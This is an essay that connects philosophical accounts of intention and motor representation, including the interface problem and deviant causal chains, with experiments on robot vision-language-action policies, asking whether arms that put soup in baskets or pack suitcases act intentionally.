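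The higher levels also leave much about a movement open. An intention to pick up a cup doesn't settle the type of grip, the force or the direction of approach, which depend on the cup's size, shape, position and material. Mylopoulos and Pacherie therefore favour the view that an intention *biases* what happens at the level below without determining it. The philosopher Wayne Wu has suggested that the intention does this by directing the person's attention to the cup, and that the motor system uses the information attention selects to set the details of the movement.

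Motor intentions may not really be intentions. In a 1991 experiment by Castiello, Paulignan and Jeannerod, people reached for targets that sometimes jumped to a new position during the reach. Their arms corrected course easily, but they became aware of the jump only about half a second after it happened and were not aware of the correction. We normally expect people to have conscious access to their intentions and to be able to reason with them. In *Motor Intentions*, Brozzo argues that some of what Pacherie calls motor intentions fail such requirements. Brozzo also identifies other intentions that meet them and still represent actions in as much detail as some motor representations do.

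Mylopoulos and Pacherie reply that motor intentions represent goals and bring them about, as other intentions do, and that higher levels of intention keep them consistent with the person's plans. They also doubt that Brozzo's alternative differs from their own notion of proximal intentions. The dispute is partly about the word "intention", but it also affects which parts of an action count as intended. If Brozzo is right, the automatic correction of the reach is part of an intentional action, but the person does not intend it.

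### Evidence that motor representations represent outcomes

A motor representation specifies an outcome, and often the details of a movement that would achieve it, in a form used to control the body rather than to reason. Researchers disagree about how much of its content concerns the outcome. If motor representations specified only joint angles and muscle forces, we could learn from them how the person's arm moved but not what the movement was for.

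Butterfill and Sinigaglia argue that some motor representations represent outcomes such as grasping. A person can grasp something with a hand, the mouth, ordinary pliers, or reverse pliers, which close on the object when the hand opens. A representation of grasping must capture what these very different movements have in common. It may also have to distinguish movements that look the same, since closing the fingers where there is no object isn't grasping.

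This suggests two types of experiment. Researchers can keep the outcome the same and change the movement, or do the reverse, while recording a sign of motor processing such as the firing of neurons. Umiltà and colleagues did the first type with monkeys that used both kinds of pliers. For the second, researchers have compared grasping something to eat it with grasping it to put it somewhere, and the same grasping movement with and without an object. In both types, some signals corresponded to the outcome rather than to the details of the movement.

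A signal can carry information about an outcome without representing it, as tree rings carry information about a tree's age that the tree never uses. So Butterfill and Sinigaglia also argue that the motor system uses this information. For example, the best grip for a frying pan depends on whether one is going to carry it or empty it. The motor system also predicts the effects of a movement, compares them with what the senses report, and corrects any difference. The hand alone has more than 20 degrees of freedom, so predicting everything joint by joint would take a lot of computation, and representing outcomes would simplify the prediction.

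This last step shows that such representations would be useful, which is weaker than showing that a particular signal is one of them. But together with the experiments, it makes a good case. The conclusion also matters for systems that don't reason, because if Butterfill and Sinigaglia are right, a motor representation can direct a movement at an outcome in much the way an intention does, by representing the outcome and causing movements that normally bring it about.

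### The interface problem

Butterfill and Sinigaglia argue that intentions and motor representations differ in format. A line on a map and a written list of instructions can have the same content, such as a route, in different formats. The format affects what is easy to do with them. For example, reversing the route is easier with the map.

Some of the evidence comes from how people imagine actions. The time people take to imagine moving an object is closely related to the time they would take to move it, and grasping a cup is harder to imagine when its handle is at an awkward angle. By contrast, someone who has only read about basketball can think about taking a shot without these limits.

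An experiment on mental rotation makes it harder to explain this by a difference in content. People are less accurate at judging whether a picture shows a left or a right hand when the hand is in a position that would be awkward for a real hand. Comparable judgements about rotated letters show no such effect. Patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that impairs motor representation, do equally well with hands and letters. They see the same pictures and perform the same task as everyone else, so a difference in content probably doesn't explain the result.

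Intentions have to combine with beliefs in reasoning, which suggests that they have the form of propositions. A person can intend to cross seven different bridges in 48 hours without having decided which seven. It is hard to see how a representation in motor form could have that content.

This difference gives rise to what Butterfill and Sinigaglia call the *interface problem*. The person on the wheel intends to pull the lever, and their motor representations specify reaching for, grasping and pulling that same lever. The two sets of outcomes *match*, meaning that achieving one would normally cause or constitute, at least in part, achieving the other. The problem is to explain this match, since it isn't a coincidence.

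The intention to pull the lever might cause motor representations with suitable contents. This is a more natural answer than that the sight of the lever triggers both, because people also form intentions about things they can't see, and what they see doesn't trigger motor representations in any simple way. But it seems to require a process that translates from the format of intentions to that of motor representations, and Butterfill and Sinigaglia object that nothing is known about such a process, or even how to investigate it.

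### Four proposed solutions

Butterfill and Sinigaglia's own solution is *demonstrative deference*. Someone who points to a line on a map and says "Follow this route!" refers to the route without describing it, because the line shows which route is meant. In the same way, someone might imagine several ways of performing a task, find one that works and think "Do that!" The motor representation determines which action "that" refers to. The intention then matches the motor representation because it gets part of its content from that representation.

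Mylopoulos and Pacherie object that this proposal presupposes what it should explain. A person who says "Follow this route!" has to point to the correct line. Likewise, an intention has to defer to the correct motor representation, and selecting it seems to require the translation the proposal was meant to avoid.

They propose *motor schemas* instead. A motor schema stores the general form of a type of action and leaves some values open. For reaching, these may include the distance from the hand to the target and the angle of the elbow. A person who has learned to perform an action also has an "executable" concept of it. A figure-skating fan may have a concept of a triple salchow from watching others, but only someone who can do the jump has an executable one. When an intention contains an executable concept, the concept activates the schema associated with it through learning, and attention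 and perception help fill in the open values. Shepherd replies that the concept belongs to reasoning and the schema to motor control, so the link between them still needs explaining.

Shepherd's solution is that some proximal intentions have a *dual format*, with propositional content for reasoning and motor content for controlling movement. The evidence comes from experiments in which people move a cursor to a target on a screen without seeing their hand. The experimenters rotate the visual feedback so that the cursor moves at 45 degrees to the hand's direction. In a study by Mazzoni and Krakauer, people who learned of the rotation aimed at a neighbouring target and immediately hit the correct one, but then their movements began to drift away from it. Their motor systems kept correcting the difference between the cursor's expected and observed movement, even though the participants were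 succeeding at the task.

In these experiments, where people intend to aim sets the point around which their motor system adapts. Shepherd takes this as a sign that the intention has motor content. Mylopoulos and Pacherie reply that the results show only close coordination, which could also hold between two states with different formats. Shepherd makes better use of the experiments to argue against deference. When Taylor and Ivry gave participants 320 trials instead of 80, the participants learned to counteract the drift and almost eliminated their errors, overriding their motor systems rather than deferring to them.

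Gabriele Ferretti and Silvano Zipoli Caiani hold that intentions and motor representations at least partly share a motor format and can therefore interact directly. In one experiment they cite, the words "long" and "short" on rods affected how people moved their arms to grasp the rods. In another, reading verbs for movements of the hand, foot or mouth activated the corresponding motor areas of the brain. Chen objects in *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?* that the proposal may tacitly assume translation. If part of an intention's propositional content can appear in motor form, we still need an explanation of how it comes to be in that form.

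Christensen (2020) thinks, in *The skill of translating thought into action*, that all four solutions accept too much of the original problem. Motor control researchers have commonly assumed that translation occurs, and not knowing how it works is as good a reason to study it as to rule it out. If translation is possible, an intention doesn't need a motor format to affect movement. Christensen adds that associations can't be the whole explanation, because they can link only existing representations, and people fluently perform actions they have never performed before.

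Christensen also argues that thought and motor control are less separate than the problem assumes. People asked to memorise letters on the undersides of cups remembered fewer when they also had to open drawers and turn the cups over, which suggests that planning movements uses working memory. A patient known as DF, who had damage to a visual pathway involved in recognising objects, could grasp things normally but had trouble choosing the appropriate part to grasp, such as the handle. Mylopoulos and Pacherie report a similar overlap. People opened their hands wider for a shrunken copy of a normally large matchbox than for a matchbox of the same size from a brand whose boxes are normally smaller.

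This evidence makes the sharp division between the two systems hard to defend. But Christensen uses "translation" broadly, to mean any systematic production of a suitably related content. Saying that translation in this sense occurs does not explain how it works, so part of Butterfill and Sinigaglia's question remains. The remaining question is what mechanism lets the two systems interact, and it no longer suggests that their interaction should be impossible.

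### The nervous climber

The connection between intention and movement also matters for the causal theory of action. Davidson imagines a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and danger. The climber knows that loosening his hold would achieve this, and the thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His belief and desire give him a reason to let go and cause his hands to loosen, but he does not let go intentionally.

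Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes primary deviance, where the movement isn't an action, as in the climber's case, from secondary deviance, where the movement is intentional but the outcome isn't, as with the stampeding pigs. Davidson considers requiring that the belief and desire first cause a desire to loosen the hold, but this new desire could unnerve the climber too. The belief and desire have to cause the movement "in the right way", and Davidson despairs of spelling out what that way is.

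Alfred Mele answers that the intention must be the *proximate* cause of the action, with nothing such as an attack of nerves in between. But motor processes lie between a person's intention and the movement of their arm, so we still need to know which intermediate steps are compatible with intentional action. Other philosophers require the movement to be *sensitive* to circumstances. The climber's loosening grip doesn't meet this requirement, because it would have loosened in the same way on a stickier rope, and would have loosened even if the climber had realised that a safety latch was attached. Harry Frankfurt holds that the person must be guiding the movement while it happens.

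Motor representations can help make this more precise. Mylopoulos and Pacherie discuss a suitor, John, who intends to kneel and propose but is so overcome with emotion on seeing his beloved that he sinks to his knees. They suggest that in many such cases the causal chain leaves out motor intentions. John's intention caused the kneeling, but not through a motor representation of kneeling.

Chen argues that motor representations can't solve the problem. In one of Chen's cases, Jane intends to raise her hand to ask a question. A spasm from a neurological condition lifts her arm just as she would have lifted it, while her motor representation of the movement remains normal. Her hand goes up as she intended and as the motor representation specified, but she doesn't raise it intentionally.

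Jane's case shows that an accurate motor representation isn't enough if it merely accompanies the movement. But Mylopoulos and Pacherie require the motor intention to help *cause* the movement, and here the spasm causes it instead. In Chen's example, the spasm is also independent of Jane's intention, so even a defender of the simplest causal theory could deny that she acted intentionally.

In a more troublesome version of Davidson's example, the climber's fear sets off a complete motor representation of releasing the rope, rather than making their hands go limp. This representation opens the fingers and adjusts their movement when the rope sticks. The motor system is now guiding the movement towards an outcome, but the climber still never chose to let go. The deviance now lies in the link between the climber's attitudes and the motor representation.

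The sensitivity requirement helps show what is missing. The climber's fingers now adjust to the stickiness of the rope, but they would still open if the climber noticed the safety latch and no longer saw any reason to let go. In an intentional release, the motor representation would be active because the climber had decided to let go, and a timely change of mind would stop the release. So guidance by motor representations is part of what "in the right way" means, but an intention must also select and control those representations. How it does so is the interface problem again. These two conditions can be checked separately, but they fall short of the complete definition that Davidson despaired of, since someone may yet find a deviant chain that meets both.

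### What connects a movement to a goal

The typist's finger movements and the exact bend of the driver's elbow are part of intentional actions because the processes that produce them are directed at an outcome the person intends. The same movement could come from a spasm and not be part of any action, so we can't tell which it is by looking at the movement alone.

So the robot's half-centimetre displacements do not each need their own goal, but if no representation of the cup being off the table helped to produce them, that would count against intentional action. Having separate parts for planning and movement does not guarantee this connection, because the plan might not affect the movement.

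The experiments with pliers suggest a way to look for a motor representation of an outcome in a robot. An engineer could give the robot a gripper that closes when its motor runs in the opposite direction, retrain it, and see whether any internal state correlates with grasping rather than with the motor's direction. The engineer could then change that state and see whether the movement changes too. A positive result would show that the robot has something like a motor representation of an outcome. By itself, it would not show that the robot grasps the cup for a reason, because the modified climber's hands also have that much guidance.

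## A robot arm putting soup in a basket: following an instruction or replaying a movement

A robot arm is told to put a can of alphabet soup in a basket. It picks up the can from among other groceries on a table, carries it across and lets go above the basket. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, describe a policy that does this on command, but when someone moves the basket five centimetres to the left, the soup ends up on the floor. So perhaps the arm was only repeating a movement that normally leaves soup in a basket, rather than trying to put it there.

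The scene comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks that many robotics groups use to train and compare policies. The policy is a vision-language-action model, which produces movements from camera images and a written instruction.

### From an instruction to a movement

Most of these policies start from a vision-language model, a network that engineers train to connect images with text, for example by answering questions about photographs. The model divides the camera images into patches and the instruction into tokens, and represents each patch and token as a list of numbers, called its activations. Each layer updates these numbers by combining information from different patches and tokens. The activations for the word "soup" can therefore depend on the part of the image that shows the can.

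A second network, often called the action expert, generates the movement from these activations. In π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, the expert has 18 layers, each of which draws on the vision-language part. Each low-level output consists of seven numbers: three for the gripper's displacement, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it.

The expert computes a series of outputs at once, which engineers call an *action chunk*. A chunk from π0.5 contains 50 outputs and would last just over three seconds at 15 outputs a second. *From Pixels to Actions* (Fan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer policy, NEO-VLA, which produces chunks of 30. In tests on a real arm, the robot carried out each chunk as the policy had predicted it. New camera images can't alter the movement during such a chunk. If the can slips, the policy can correct for it only in the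 next chunk.

Some policies output discrete tokens. Engineers reuse some rarely used tokens from the language model's vocabulary as commands to the robot (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*). OpenVLA, an open-source policy, divides the range of each of its seven output numbers into 256 bins and emits seven tokens in a row, one for each number. A small disturbance inside the network can push a number into the wrong bin, and the error then affects the tokens that follow.

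π0.5 and NEO-VLA use *flow matching* instead, which produces continuous numbers. Let *a* be a chunk from a human demonstration and ε a chunk of random noise of the same size. For a value τ between 0 and 1, training mixes the two:

*a*_τ = (1 − τ)ε + τ*a*

The expert receives this mixture, the value of τ, and the context *c*, which includes the images and the instruction. It has to predict the direction from the noise to the demonstration, which is *a* − ε. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, write the training loss as

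L(θ) = E ‖*v*_θ(*a*_τ, τ, *c*) − (*a* − ε)‖²

where *v*_θ is the expert's prediction and E is the average over demonstrations, noise and values of τ. To produce a movement, the policy starts from fresh noise and takes a number of small steps, typically ten, in the direction the expert predicts.

This loss measures only how closely the policy matches the people who steered the robot in the demonstrations, not where the soup ends up. Those people were watching the basket, so if the basket stood in many different places, the policy could match them only by responding to its position. If the basket always stood in roughly the same place, a fixed path would match them nearly as well.

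### The descriptions of one chunk

Take the chunk in which the arm carries the can over the last stretch and lets go. If all goes well, at least five descriptions of it are true, and the arm does each thing by doing the one before:

- It makes 50 small displacements of the gripper and opens it near the end.
- It releases the can above a certain point on the table.
- It puts the soup in the basket.
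- It carries out the instruction.
- It tidies the table.

We can set aside the last description because it is true only if someone wants the groceries cleared away, and nothing in the images or the instruction indicates that. A person could also follow the instruction without knowing that it was part of tidying up.

The second and third descriptions matter most. Releasing the can above that point is putting it in the basket only if the basket is there. If the basket hardly moved during training, a state that represents the point and a state that represents the basket would produce the same movements and have the same loss. To find out which state selects the output, we need a case where the two would produce different movements.

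### Replaying one task's activations in another scene

Grant, Zhao and Wang tried to distinguish following an instruction from replaying a movement by altering a policy's activations. They ran the policy on task A, such as putting the soup in the basket, and recorded its activations at every step. Then they gave it a different scene and instruction, for task B, and overwrote some of its activations with the recorded ones. They reasoned that a policy with a concept of task A would apply it to the objects in the new scene, while a policy that replays coordinates would follow the path from task A. The whole study covers more than 420,000 runs and six policies, five that take instructions and a control that does not.

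Grant and colleagues scored each run by comparing the direction of the arm's outputs with that of its outputs in each of the two original tasks. The table gives the share of runs that were closer to the injected task, first without the near-ties and then with them.

| Policy | Episodes | Near-ties left out | Near-ties included |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% |
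| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% (from gripper velocity, 180 episodes) |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% |

The figure for π0.5 is the most striking, and it holds up fairly well on a stricter measure. When the researchers compared the shape of the whole path in 338 episodes, 87% were closer to the injected task. The content of the activations also matters, because injecting random numbers of the same overall size made the policy fail, but its movements resembled the injected task no more than chance would predict.

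The researchers concluded that the policy's movements are "coordinate-bound motor programs": the scene determines which one runs, and the expert then executes it regardless of where objects now are. The injection results for π0.5 are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The researchers overwrote layers 16 and 17 of the expert, which are its last two because the numbering starts at 0. After those layers, little computation remains in which the new scene could affect the movement.

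The paper's own mathematics makes this clear. Let *a*_A be the chunk from task A, ε_A the noise it started from, and ε_B the noise in the new run. With the expert's activations overwritten, the resulting chunk is

*a*_A + (ε_B − ε_A)

This formula does not depend on the camera images, so if the new run also starts from the old noise, the policy reproduces the old chunk exactly. Suppose we recorded the nerve signals to a person's arm while they put soup in a basket, and later sent the same signals to their muscles at a different table. Their hand would go to where the basket used to be. This would show that the signals specify a movement, but not that the person had ignored the basket when they first made the movement.

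The lower rate for SmolVLA is also hard to interpret. Grant and colleagues attribute it to the policy's design, which alternates layers that draw on the vision-language part with layers that do not. But in SmolVLA they overwrote only part of what each layer passes on, so information about the new scene could still get through.

The same problem affects the most vivid result, which comes from a real arm. The researchers trained π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks, and it succeeded in 160 of 210 attempts. They then told the arm to put a soft toy in a bowl while injecting activations from stacking two blocks, and it went for the blocks in 26 of 26 runs. When they swapped the instruction and the injected activations, it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 runs. Without injection, it never did the wrong task in 49 runs.

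Next, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had stood during the recording. In all 50 runs the arm went to the old position, closed on air, or on the wrong block if one was there, and released at the recorded place. Without injection, and with the ordinary instruction for the task, the arm on the same table reached for the object in its new position. The 50 runs therefore show what a recorded movement does when nothing can correct it.

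Runs in which nobody tampered with the policy give better evidence for the coordinate view. In one long LIBERO task, π0.5 failed from all 25 starting layouts in one range but succeeded from 23 of 25 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring ranges. Changing the name of the object in the instruction while keeping the scene fixed made no statistically significant difference to where the gripper ended up. However, Grant and colleagues note that the policy might still be using positions relative to the whole scene instead of absolute ones. They could have checked this by shifting the entire simulated world, but did not.

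### Taking away the instruction

To find out whether the instruction helps to explain the movement, Grant and colleagues replaced it with an empty string.

The effect of removing the instruction depended on the scene. One group of LIBERO tasks uses a single scene with several possible goals, so only the instruction determines which one to pursue. On these tasks, π0.5 succeeded 92.6% of the time with the correct instruction and 5.8% with none. In another group, the objects on the table largely reveal the task, and π0.5's success fell from 91.0% to 31.6%. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA with continuous outputs, succeeded 96% of the time on that second group without an instruction, compared with 100% normally. The instruction therefore does not explain its movement when it puts the soup in the basket in those scenes.

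SmolVLA, by contrast, failed all 500 attempts on the same group when given no instruction. A policy that has never received an empty instruction may fail just because the input is unfamiliar, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that SmolVLA follows instructions well.

In a more revealing test, Fei, Wang and colleagues (*LIBERO-Plus*, 2025) changed the instruction from "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", with both objects in view. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to still go for the soup. In a small test by Grant and colleagues, π0.5 completed the task in 29 of 30 runs after being told *not* to do it.

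A more careful intervention than replaying whole movements provides evidence on the other side. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then altered activations in the vision-language part, leaving the expert free to respond to the scene. With filler alone, π0.5 did the intended task in 12 of 150 runs. Adding a single pattern of activation, calculated from runs with the true instruction, raised this to 113. A random pattern of the same size gave 6 successful runs, and an alteration taken from another task gave 2. Some intervention of this kind worked in four of the five policies, but not in OpenVLA-OFT.

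Most of these policies contain a state that differs from task to task and helps select the movement. This is part of what Davidson's account requires, and it resembles the way a person's intention selects a motor representation. But the state might represent the soup being in the basket, or it might work more like a track number on a record. The experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because the researchers calculated the pattern from tasks the policy could already do in the same scene.

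### Which words and internal states alter the movement

To examine the wording more closely, Wulff and Cangelosi took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations, altered the instruction in five ways, and measured the effect inside the experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The five changes were using a synonym, using a broader term (such as "fruit" for "apple"), reversing a direction (such as "left" to "right"), naming an object that was not in the scene, and deleting the instruction.

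Their basic technique is activation patching. They run the policy with the altered instruction, restore the original activations at one layer, and see how the error changes:

effect of layer ℓ = error with the original activations restored at ℓ − error with the altered instruction

The error is the flow-matching loss, measured against the original demonstration. A large effect means the layer carries a difference in wording that matters to the movement. Measuring this effect directly takes a separate run for each layer, so the researchers mostly used a gradient-based estimate that needs less computation, and checked selected layers exactly.

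Reversed directions had the largest estimated effects in the early layers of both policies, and deleting the instruction also had a considerable effect. Synonyms and broader terms had much smaller effects. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. A person told to "put the umbrella in the basket" who saw no umbrella would stop or ask what was meant, but the policy's predictions stayed about as close to the original demonstration as they did when the instruction used another word for soup.

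This fits the suspicion that words do more to choose where the arm moves than to identify an object. But the results for π0.5 are shaky, because its gradient estimates barely correlated with the exact measurements (0.09, against 0.95 for GR00T N1.7), and for reversed directions the two methods disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative. The study also used recorded data, so no robot moved. As Wulff and Cangelosi point out, comparing every prediction with the original demonstration can show that a word influences the movement, but not that the policy interprets the word correctly. We can't tell whether changing "left plate" to "right plate" would have sent the arm to the right plate.

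Häon and colleagues found internal states whose meaning is easier to read. A common component of these networks, the feed-forward layer, produces a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

FFN(*x*) = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*)*w*ᵢ

Only the weights *f*ᵢ(*x*), not the vectors *w*ᵢ, depend on the input. Each vector makes some tokens more likely, so the researchers could list the tokens it favours most. Some vectors favoured words for slowness, speed or upward motion, even though the finished policy emits only commands to the robot. The researchers then held the weights for a group of these vectors at a chosen value while the policy ran.

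In simulation, raising the "fast" group made OpenVLA move its gripper about 28% further on average than raising the "slow" group did. In tests of a version of π0 on a real arm, raising the "low" group made the arm carry a toy penguin along a lower path, and raising the "slow" group reduced the size of the steps the model predicted while moving a toy seal. Raising random groups made little difference. But raising the "high" and "fast" groups also left the predictions close to normal, perhaps because the policy already moved about as high and fast as its training examples allowed.

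Häon and colleagues never labelled the demonstrations as slow or low, so the link between word and movement must come partly from what the model learned before its robot training. A state connected with the word "slow" helps cause slow movement. But this concerns the manner of the movement rather than its outcome, since an arm can move slowly towards a basket or towards the place where a basket used to be.

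### Newer policies and moved objects

Moving the basket, like giving the monkeys pliers, changes the movement needed to reach the same goal. Fei and colleagues built a benchmark, also called LIBERO-Plus, with 10,030 tasks that vary the layout of objects, the camera position, the arm's starting position, the wording, the lighting, the background and the noise in the images. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, succeeded on 53.6% of them.

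By November 2026, NEO-VLA had reached 89.7%, compared with 84.4% for π0.5. Fan and colleagues removed the separate image-processing network that most such policies use, and gave the expert access to early layers that still contain fine spatial detail. With a moved camera, NEO-VLA scored 94.5%, compared with 13.8% for π0. It also scored 82.4% on changed layouts, which looks like good evidence that it responds to where the objects are.

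But a "layout" change in LIBERO-Plus can mean adding irrelevant objects as well as moving the target. Fei and colleagues found that several earlier policies performed well with extra objects and badly with moved targets. Another benchmark, LIBERO-Pro, scores moved objects separately. On that benchmark, NEO-VLA succeeded 98.0% of the time with reworded instructions, 3.0% with moved objects and 6.3% with changed tasks. π0.5 did better with moved objects (20.8%) and worse with changed tasks (0.8%).

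Other designs from 2026 have different weaknesses. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) reports that a policy that learns to predict how the scene will develop scores 89.9% on changed layouts but only 41.5% with a moved camera. According to *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), outputs in fixed world coordinates are brittle because the same interaction can require very different numbers in different scenes. Its policy expresses movements in a local frame that depends on what the policy observes, and scores 82.1% on changed layouts and 69.7% with a moved camera. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) separates a planner from the part that moves the arm. Rewording the instruction has little effect because the planner handles the change, much as in robots that write out their steps. The movement part still adapts poorly to new object positions and scores 67.3%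 on changed layouts.

Results on real arms are more encouraging. After training on 50 demonstrations per scene, NEO-VLA attempted three tasks 20 times each, such as placing a tennis ball on a can, and succeeded 12, 17 and 13 times. Half of the attempts used conditions outside the training set. These results and the arm that reached for the displaced object make it implausible that such policies always replay fixed coordinates. They seem to adjust to moved objects within a range that depends on their training, and the LIBERO-Pro changes often fall outside that range.

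### Whether it is like a habit

Suppose someone moves the forks to a different kitchen drawer, and the next morning another member of the household opens the old drawer to get a fork. Their movement was tied to the forks' old location, but they were still trying to get a fork, and they would have got one intentionally if nobody had moved the forks. Similarly, if the arm drops the soup on the floor after the basket is moved, it does not follow that the arm wasn't putting soup in the basket when the basket was in its usual place.

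The person's reach counts as an attempt to get a fork because of how the habit connects with the rest of what they do. They opened the drawer because they wanted a fork, and would have left it shut if they had decided to eat with their hands. When they find the drawer empty, they look elsewhere. If they are told beforehand that the forks have moved, they may still go to the old drawer, but they won't keep reaching into it once they find it empty. The burst pipe was the same kind of test for the man at the pump.

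Some of these connections exist in the robot. When π0.5 has learned several tasks in the same scene, the instruction strongly affects which one it does, and the filler-text experiment shows that an internal state helps produce this effect. The robot also uses fresh camera images for each new chunk. When Fei and colleagues replaced all the images with black frames, success fell nearly to zero, so these policies are not following a path blindly.

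A person with a habit of picking up the soup can pick up the tomato sauce instead when asked, and can usually stop when told to. The policies that Fei and colleagues tested mostly failed to switch objects when asked, and π0.5 failed to stop in the small trial with negated instructions. Low scores on changed tasks in LIBERO-Pro suggest that policies still have difficulty with new goals. These failures are stronger evidence against intentional action than the failures with moved baskets, since a clumsy or inflexible person can also miss a basket.

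A movement copied from someone else can still be intentional. Children copy their parents' ways of tying shoelaces, and nobody concludes that they tie their shoelaces unintentionally. The test is whether the child can now use the movement for an end and give it up when it no longer serves that end. This is a reply to the objection that a human habit gets its purpose from the person's own past, because they once opened that drawer deliberately, whereas the robot copied its movements from people who were steering it.

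By that standard, "putting the soup in the basket" overstates what OpenVLA-OFT does intentionally in scenes where it succeeds without an instruction and keeps reaching for the soup when asked for something else. The case for π0.5 is stronger in the scene with several learned goals, because the instruction selects the movement there. To strengthen it further, researchers would need to move the basket during the task, with no injection, and see whether the arm changes course or retrieves the can after a miss.

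## A robot that states its steps in words before it moves

The policies that put soup in baskets turn an instruction directly into a movement. Other robots first write down their next steps, which makes them look more like the person on the wheel, who decided to pull the lever before reaching for it. But the written steps can accompany a movement without guiding it, just as Jane's motor representation accompanied the spasm that raised her hand.

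### From a suitcase to a motor command

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's robots run on two models. The *planner* is a vision-language model that takes the user's request, looks up information, divides the task into steps and uses camera images to judge when each step is finished. The *mover* is a vision-language-action model that receives one step at a time and turns it into movement. It can also write out its own reasoning before moving the robot.

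When a user asks the robot to pack for a trip, the wording goes through four levels:

1. "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London" is the user's request.
2. "Pack the rain jacket into the luggage" is a step that the planner sends to the mover.
3. "Pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe" is a shorter segment, written by the mover, that takes a few seconds.
4. "Move the gripper to the left" is a single motion, also written by the mover.

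The mover uses the last item on the list and the camera images to compute the numbers that drive the arm. Reading the list upwards gives the answers to Anscombe's question "Why?". The robot writes out the whole series before the arm moves, whereas the man at the pump gave his answers when someone asked him.

The planner gets from the first level to the second by checking the user's itinerary and the weather forecast. A forecast of rain is a reason to pack the jacket, and the soup task contained no comparable reason. We could test whether the robot packs the jacket *because* of the forecast by changing the forecast to sunshine and seeing whether the robot leaves the jacket in the wardrobe.

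In a recorded run, a humanoid robot called Apollo was packing objects into a white bag. The mover itself wrote that the next step was to pick up a yellow tennis ball with the left hand, and added the motion "left arm moves forward". Once the hand had closed on the ball, the mover changed the next step to putting it in the bag. When a purple water bottle later slipped out of the right hand and landed near the left, the mover wrote that the next step was to pick it up with the left hand.

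### What the planner adds

Google DeepMind tested the system on eight long tasks, such as sorting rubbish by local rules, and scored how much of each task the robot completed. The mover with its own written reasoning scored at most 44%. With the planner added, the score was often near 80%.

This comparison overstates what the words contribute, because the planner is a larger model and can search the web, which three of the eight tasks require. A better comparison keeps the mover and changes the planner, and it shows that what the planner writes makes a large difference to what the arm achieves. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, as planner, 44.5% of the steps failed, compared with 22% with the specialised planner. Wrong plans or instructions accounted for most of the difference, falling from 25.5% to 9%. The mover's own failures also fell, from 13% to 9%, perhaps because better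 instructions are easier to carry out.

### Phrases, subtasks and current releases

The lowest level of wording has a precedent in RT-H, a policy that Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *RT-H*, built to put short phrases such as "move arm forward" between the task and the movement. If *g* is the task, *o* the camera image, *z* the phrase and *a* the low-level output, then

π(*a*, *z* | *o*, *g*) = π_h(*z* | *o*, *g*) π_l(*a* | *o*, *g*, *z*)

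The robot uses the first factor to select a phrase and the second to select a movement given that phrase. The second factor also includes *o* and *g*, because the phrase leaves much of the movement unspecified. When the phrase was "move arm forward", the arm also veered towards a napkin dispenser and tilted to grasp the napkin. The phrase biases the movement without fixing its details, much as a person's intention does.

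On eight difficult tasks with ten attempts each, RT-H outperformed RT-2, a similar policy without the phrases, by 15% on average. Belkhale and colleagues also replaced each phrase with an arbitrary number. Performance fell sharply, even though the numbers distinguished exactly the same movements. So the phrases did more than identify movements. The policy could use relationships it had already learned between phrases such as "move arm forward" and "move arm left".

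A program used the recorded movements to generate more than 2,500 different phrases for RT-H's training examples. During training, the phrases were like the detective's list in Anscombe's example, because they recorded what the arm had done. When the trained policy runs, the phrase comes first and helps determine the movement, so it works like the shopping list. People could also type in a different phrase while the arm was moving, and with these corrections RT-H succeeded nearly every time.

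π0.5 writes at a higher level. Asked to clean a kitchen, it first predicts a subtask such as "pick up the plate", and then computes the movement from the subtask and the images without using the original request. In Physical Intelligence's 2025 tests, the runner-up to the full model was a version that had learned to predict subtasks in training but did not write any while it ran. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from what the policy learns by practising such predictions.

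Google DeepMind has kept the division between planner and mover. In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a mover that controls a humanoid's whole body and a planner that can coordinate several robots. Version 2.5 of the mover followed on 10 November (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). By contrast, the vision-language part of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, which researchers still used for comparison in November, passes activations to the action expert without writing a sentence first.

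### Changing the words to see whether the arm follows

Researchers can test whether a written step guides the movement by replacing it with a different one. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, did this with DeepThinkVLA, a policy that writes a short passage of reasoning before every chunk of ten outputs. They used the ten LIBERO tasks that share a single scene, so the image alone doesn't reveal the goal. They swapped object names in the instruction, in the written reasoning, or in both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". Each condition had 600 runs.

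| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong object | 20.8 percentage points lower |
| Wrong object | Correct | 38.0 points lower |
| Wrong object | Wrong object | 85.8 points lower |

The robot's written reasoning helps to cause its movements. When the instruction was wrong, inserting the correct reasoning recovered 47.8 points, and all ten tasks improved. When only the reasoning was wrong, the arm sometimes went for the wrong object. In one run, it lifted the cream cheese box instead of turning on the stove.

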